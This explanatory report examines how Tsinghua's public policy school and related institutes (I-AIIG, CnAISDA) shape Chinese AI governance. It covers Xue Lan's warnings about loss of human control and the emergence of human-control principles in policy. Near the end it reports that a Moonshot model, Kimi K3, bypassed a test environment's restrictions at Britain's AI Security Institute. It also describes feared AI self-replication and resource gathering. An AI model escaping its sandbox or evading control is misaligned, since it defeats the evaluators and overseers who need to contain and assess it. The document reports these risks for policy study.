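Tsinghua's strength in engineering helps explain why the university took up innovation policy, but not why so much of that work ended up in SPPM. Policy researchers at Tsinghua could consult experts on almost any technology, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering had good reason to choose the university as a partner. But well before SPPM opened, Tsinghua was already studying the economics of technology in its School of Economics and Management, where the doctoral program in the subject dates from 1986, according to Tsinghua University's *About RCTI*.

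Xue Lan's background better explains the school's focus on science and technology policy. Xue's doctorate from Carnegie Mellon was in engineering and public policy, which is almost exactly what CISTP works on. While at Tsinghua's Institute for 21st Century Development, Xue wrote *美国的思想库及对中国的借鉴*, an article on what China could learn from American think tanks. It describes them as a bridge between scientific knowledge and policymaking, with considerable freedom to choose their subjects and recommendations. CISTP follows this model more in connecting science to policy than in its freedom, since a ministry backed it from the start. Su Jun had also studied in the United States, as a visiting scholar at Harvard under Lewis Branscomb, a public policy specialist. In a faculty of about 60, two such people in senior posts could do a lot to set the school's direction.

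State demand best explains the timing. CISTP opened in 2003, the year the government announced it would draw up the science plan, and CSTEP opened three months after the plan's launch. The engineering institute, which has an office for strategic emerging industries, was founded the year the Politburo studied those industries. Xue (2018) also argued in *中国科技创新政策40年的回顾与反思* that the practice of reform had given policy researchers major theoretical questions to answer.

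The demand extended beyond Tsinghua. Zhejiang University opened a center with almost the same name as CSTEP in 2006, as one of four strategic research bases of the Ministry of Education, according to Zhejiang University's *Research Center for Science, Technology and Education Policy* (2017). Tsinghua's leaders also had their own motive. When CSTEP opened, the university's president, Gu Binglin, stressed how much the humanities and social sciences mattered to becoming a world-class university, according to Li's *Center for Science, Technology & Education Policy Set up*.

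Tsinghua would probably therefore have had centers like these even without Xue, but they might have been in a different school. The School of Economics and Management had the older doctoral program, and in 2004 the Ministry of Education approved its innovation center as a key research base. Xue's presence at SPPM is the most likely reason CISTP went there instead.

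## What AI governance work comes from the school, and how does it reach policy?

AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Several Tsinghua bodies with similar names work on it, but only some belong to SPPM. The best-documented links to policy are the posts that professors hold outside the school, especially those held by Xue Lan, the former dean.

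| Body | Set up | Head | Relation to the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Governance | By 2023 | Liang Zheng, as of 2023 | Based at the school |
| Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) | 2020 | Xue Lan | Separate, but shares staff |
| Institute for Intelligent Society Governance | 2021 | – | Not on the school's list of centers |
| Joint Institute for Intelligent Society | By 2024 | Su Jun | Located in the school |

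The school has its own Center for AI Governance, which Beijing's education commission approved as one of the city's research centers for the humanities and social sciences, according to Tsinghua University's *Center for AI Governance* (2024). Six other parts of the university support it, including the law school and the Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The center studies the ethics of AI, its place in education and how the public views it. It hopes to found a "Beijing School" of AI governance and to advise the national and Beijing governments.

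The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is a university-level institute that Tsinghua approved in April 2020. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chairs its academic committee. The institute aims to increase Tsinghua's influence and to provide "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in governing AI worldwide. SPPM does not count I-AIIG among its centers, according to Tsinghua University, but I-AIIG's list of postdoctoral fellows includes some with positions at the school.

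Liang Zheng connects SPPM and I-AIIG most closely. I-AIIG's *Liang Zheng Visits TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists Liang as a professor at SPPM, director of the Center for AI Governance and vice dean of I-AIIG. Liang may still direct the center, but I-AIIG's announcements from April 2026 mention only the role of vice dean.

The two "intelligent society" institutes are easy to confuse. Tsinghua set up the Institute for Intelligent Society Governance in 2021, according to ICANNWiki's *Institute for Intelligent Society Governance (Tsinghua University)*, which mentions no tie to the school. The joint institute is a partnership with a digital information company from Langfang, near Beijing. It has a team of over 30 scholars, postdocs and doctoral candidates, according to Tsinghua University (2024), and develops standards for assessing how AI affects society. It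 also aims to speed up the development of general AI in China.

### Cars, roads and AI

In a 2026 speech at a Tsinghua conference, Xue argued that AI needs supporting institutions, just as cars once needed roads and traffic rules. For the first decade or two, cars were a novelty for rich people. They became ordinary transport after Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300 and governments built suitable roads. Gas stations, car loans, insurance, driver's licenses, traffic lights and traffic laws followed. Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* has a translation of the speech.

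Xue compared today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to the engines of early cars. They still need physical infrastructure, such as data centers and electricity. Much of the rest of what they need is legal, including rules on who owns data, who is liable when a medical AI makes a mistake, and how to audit and certify a system. Xue also expects companies to benefit little from AI if they add it to existing routines instead of redesigning their work.

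Xue gave an example from California, where officials told his group a few years ago that self-driving trucks were technically ready for long highway routes. The officials still expected slow adoption because the truck drivers' unions strongly opposed it.

The comparison with cars explains well why a capable technology can take a long time to spread, but it is a poor guide to how much time governments have. Roads and traffic rules took decades to develop. But in an interview with the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*, also translated by Pekingnology, Xue warned that a new technology can now arrive "like a tsunami". Cars also posed no risk comparable to Xue's greatest worry, that people could lose control of AI.

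### Xue's warnings, and a difficulty with the remedy

In an interview published at the end of July 2026, Xue divided the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and damage to society as a whole. Xue called loss of control "the most concerning" and argued that both it and misuse had already begun to emerge. Xue especially wanted to avoid a stage at which AI systems improve themselves without human engineers, because nobody could then know how capable the systems might become. When the interviewer asked whether a pause in development could work, Xue described this danger but did not answer the question.

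Xue had expressed similar concerns before. Xue co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Xue had also signed two of the three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western experts discuss extreme risks.

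Xue favors quick, fairly light regulation. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), a transcript of Xue's answers to the US senator Bernie Sanders, describes this approach as "agile governance". Xue argues that regulators should act early, accept that their first rules will have gaps, and fix them later. They should work with companies instead of trying to outwit them, and avoid heavy penalties where a nudge may work.

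This makes sense for harms that a government can observe and correct, such as fake videos or misuse of personal data, but less for an irreversible loss of control, since there may be no chance to fix the rules afterwards. Xue would allow tougher measures against a "clear danger to public interests", but also told Sanders that uncertainty about AI's risks was one reason countries had done too little. If regulators wait until the danger is clear, they may act too late to prevent a loss of control, the risk that Xue ranks first.

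Liang's public position is close to Xue's. In an April 2026 keynote, Liang called for "a dynamic balance between development and risk prevention", according to I-AIIG's *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026). Liang supported open-source AI, which outsiders can download and adapt, but argued that it requires stronger governance.

I-AIIG also researches how governments use AI. One paper it lists, *The decision-making by citizens*, compares two kinds of automated reply to people who contact the authorities. One follows fixed rules and the other learns from data. Both made people less likely to get in touch, and the learning system had the larger effect. A drop in complaints after a city installs a chatbot therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the city has solved more problems. Another listed paper examines why some governments adopt AI to a greater degree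 than others.

### The committee and the call for human control

Expert committees are professors' most direct route to policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology set up the national AI governance committee in 2019, with Xue as chair. Xue is also a counselor to the State Council, according to Schwarzman College. The committee issued principles for AI in its first year and more detailed ethical norms in 2021. Singer and colleagues highlight the norms' call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In their view, worries about catastrophic AI risks first became prominent in Chinese policy when the norms were published.

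Chinese regulators later went further. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the change to a safety framework of September 2024, produced under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. A year later the regulator added "preventing loss of control" as a principle. In May 2026 it and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Two months later Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

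Xi's words are very close to those of the 2021 norms, but he may not have got the idea from the committee. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who heads a different center at Tsinghua, led work on a set of principles in 2019 that already called for AI to be controllable. The 2024 framework also came from the internet regulator, not the science ministry, which sponsors the committee. The committee probably helped make human control a normal part of official language, but others contributed too.

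### Research papers as a route

Professors can also write documents that officials use. The 2024 AI framework from Zhu Xufeng's science and technology governance center reportedly supported China's statements at that year's World AI Conference. "Supported" could mean that officials took ideas from the framework, or only that the framework matched what they already planned to say.

Xue's role in another paper from the same week is clearer. According to Singer and colleagues, Xue was the lead drafter of a report by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country regardless of who pays for it. The report is dated July 5, 2024, the day after the conference's opening ceremony. I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) shows the idea still in use almost two years later. It reports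 that Xue and three other scholars, speaking at Sanders's meeting in Washington, wanted countries to treat AI governance as a global public good. This is good evidence that the idea spread among experts, but not that a government acted on it.

### Speaking to other countries

The Washington meeting took place on the evening of April 29, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat from AI* (2026). The Chinese speakers joined online. I-AIIG dates the meeting April 30, presumably because it was already morning in Beijing.

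Xue told Sanders that international efforts on AI were fragmented and "not very effective". To remedy this, Xue proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology, shared standards and risk monitoring. According to the transcript, Xue also suggested "protocols for emergencies".

Five months later the two governments agreed to hold an official dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The channel resembles Xue's emergency protocols. But China's ambassador in Washington had called for cooperation on AI governance in March 2025, more than a year before Xue spoke there, so the meeting may have had little influence on the agreement.

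I-AIIG also works through the United Nations. On July 6, 2026, it and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance hosted a side event in Geneva at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Nearly 200 people attended, according to I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Co-hosts Official Side Event of the First UN Global Dialogue* (2026). The speakers included China's deputy permanent representative to the UN in Geneva and Kenya's special envoy on technology, so Xue could put proposals to diplomats in person. Xue argued that excluding researchers because of their nationality went against the values of science. His argument also served China's interest, since the United States had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist the year before.

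The other UN project will take longer to affect policy. In April 2026 the United Nations University and Tsinghua announced a joint hub for ethical AI, which I-AIIG hosts and Liang helps to coordinate. I-AIIG's *United Nations University and Tsinghua University Launch the UNU Hub* (2026) describes plans for joint research, a dual master's degree and internships. The students would prepare for careers at the UN and similar organizations, so the hub may influence policy mainly through the people it trains.

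### How much can CnAISDA do?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up to reduce the risks of advanced AI. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Peking University and research bodies under the industry ministry. I-AIIG co-hosted its launch in Paris in February 2025. In its founding document, the network called for warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe.

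Singer and colleagues describe Tsinghua as the "nucleus" of CnAISDA, whose address and telephone number are both at the university. But they single out three Tsinghua figures, Yao, Fu and Xue, who each lead a different institute outside SPPM. The school's connection to CnAISDA depends mainly on Xue and on the staff it shares with I-AIIG.

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA existed mostly to represent China abroad. Some of its members tested AI models for dangerous abilities, but the association itself did not. It had no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. Fu maintained that the association had Chinese government support, but no one had explained which department provided it or what it involved.

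That became a little clearer later in 2025, when an official from the National Development and Reform Commission publicly confirmed the government's backing. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an update by the same three researchers in AI Frontiers, reported this but found that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget.

CnAISDA was also becoming more visible in China. It hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. At the same conference, Chinese companies renewed their voluntary safety commitments under CnAISDA's name. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, had signed the first version but not the second.

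By July 2026 testing was a larger part of the association's work, at least in its plans. It held a closed meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including foreign science officials. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that Yao presented a Tsinghua team's progress on automated evaluation and on safety benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. CnAISDA promised to continue research on evaluation and to promote safety standards. But the tests still came from its members, and nothing in the account suggests that companies must submit their models to the association.

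Someone in China will need to do that testing. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to AsiaOne. The Chinese state has begun to build its own safety benchmark, as Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The concerns behind it include data leaks and false answers, which are more ordinary problems than loss of control.

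CnAISDA may also lose some of its international role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organization, then a Chinese proposal, would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The organization launched in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Two days later, CnAISDA still described itself as "representing China" in dealings with foreign safety institutes. It may keep that specialist job, since the new organization's work includes helping poorer countries use AI.

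### Access and independence

Singer and colleagues point out that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. I-AIIG's stated purpose of supporting China's international role also suggests this alignment. A scholar there can easily warn about AI in general, but it is presumably harder to accuse a Chinese ministry of neglecting the danger or to argue that China should give up an advantage for the sake of safety.

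Xue's public statements fit this pattern. In Washington, Xue conceded that China's system of AI regulation "still has weaknesses and problems", but did not name any. In the *People's Daily* interview, Xue made no comparable admission, praised Xi's "vision and foresight" and saw little reason to expect more leadership from the United States. Outsiders can't easily tell Xue's own judgment from what the post requires, though Xue may sincerely believe all of this, and speakers everywhere adjust to their audience.

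The same position lets Xue reach people an independent critic could not. Few critics of the government could warn readers of the Party's own newspaper about losing control of AI. Any objections Xue raises inside the ministry's committee may be blunter than his public writing.

This access probably matters most when the leadership is interested in an issue but has not decided what to do about it. Human control of AI was one such issue in 2021, and officials have since written it into several documents. Regulators' daily priorities have changed less. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that regulators still focused on information security and AI systems' output, and that leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as a compliance matter.

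Xue's warnings have not visibly slowed AI development. When the head of the American AI developer Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to Lee. Less than two months earlier, Xue had told *People's Daily* that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause.
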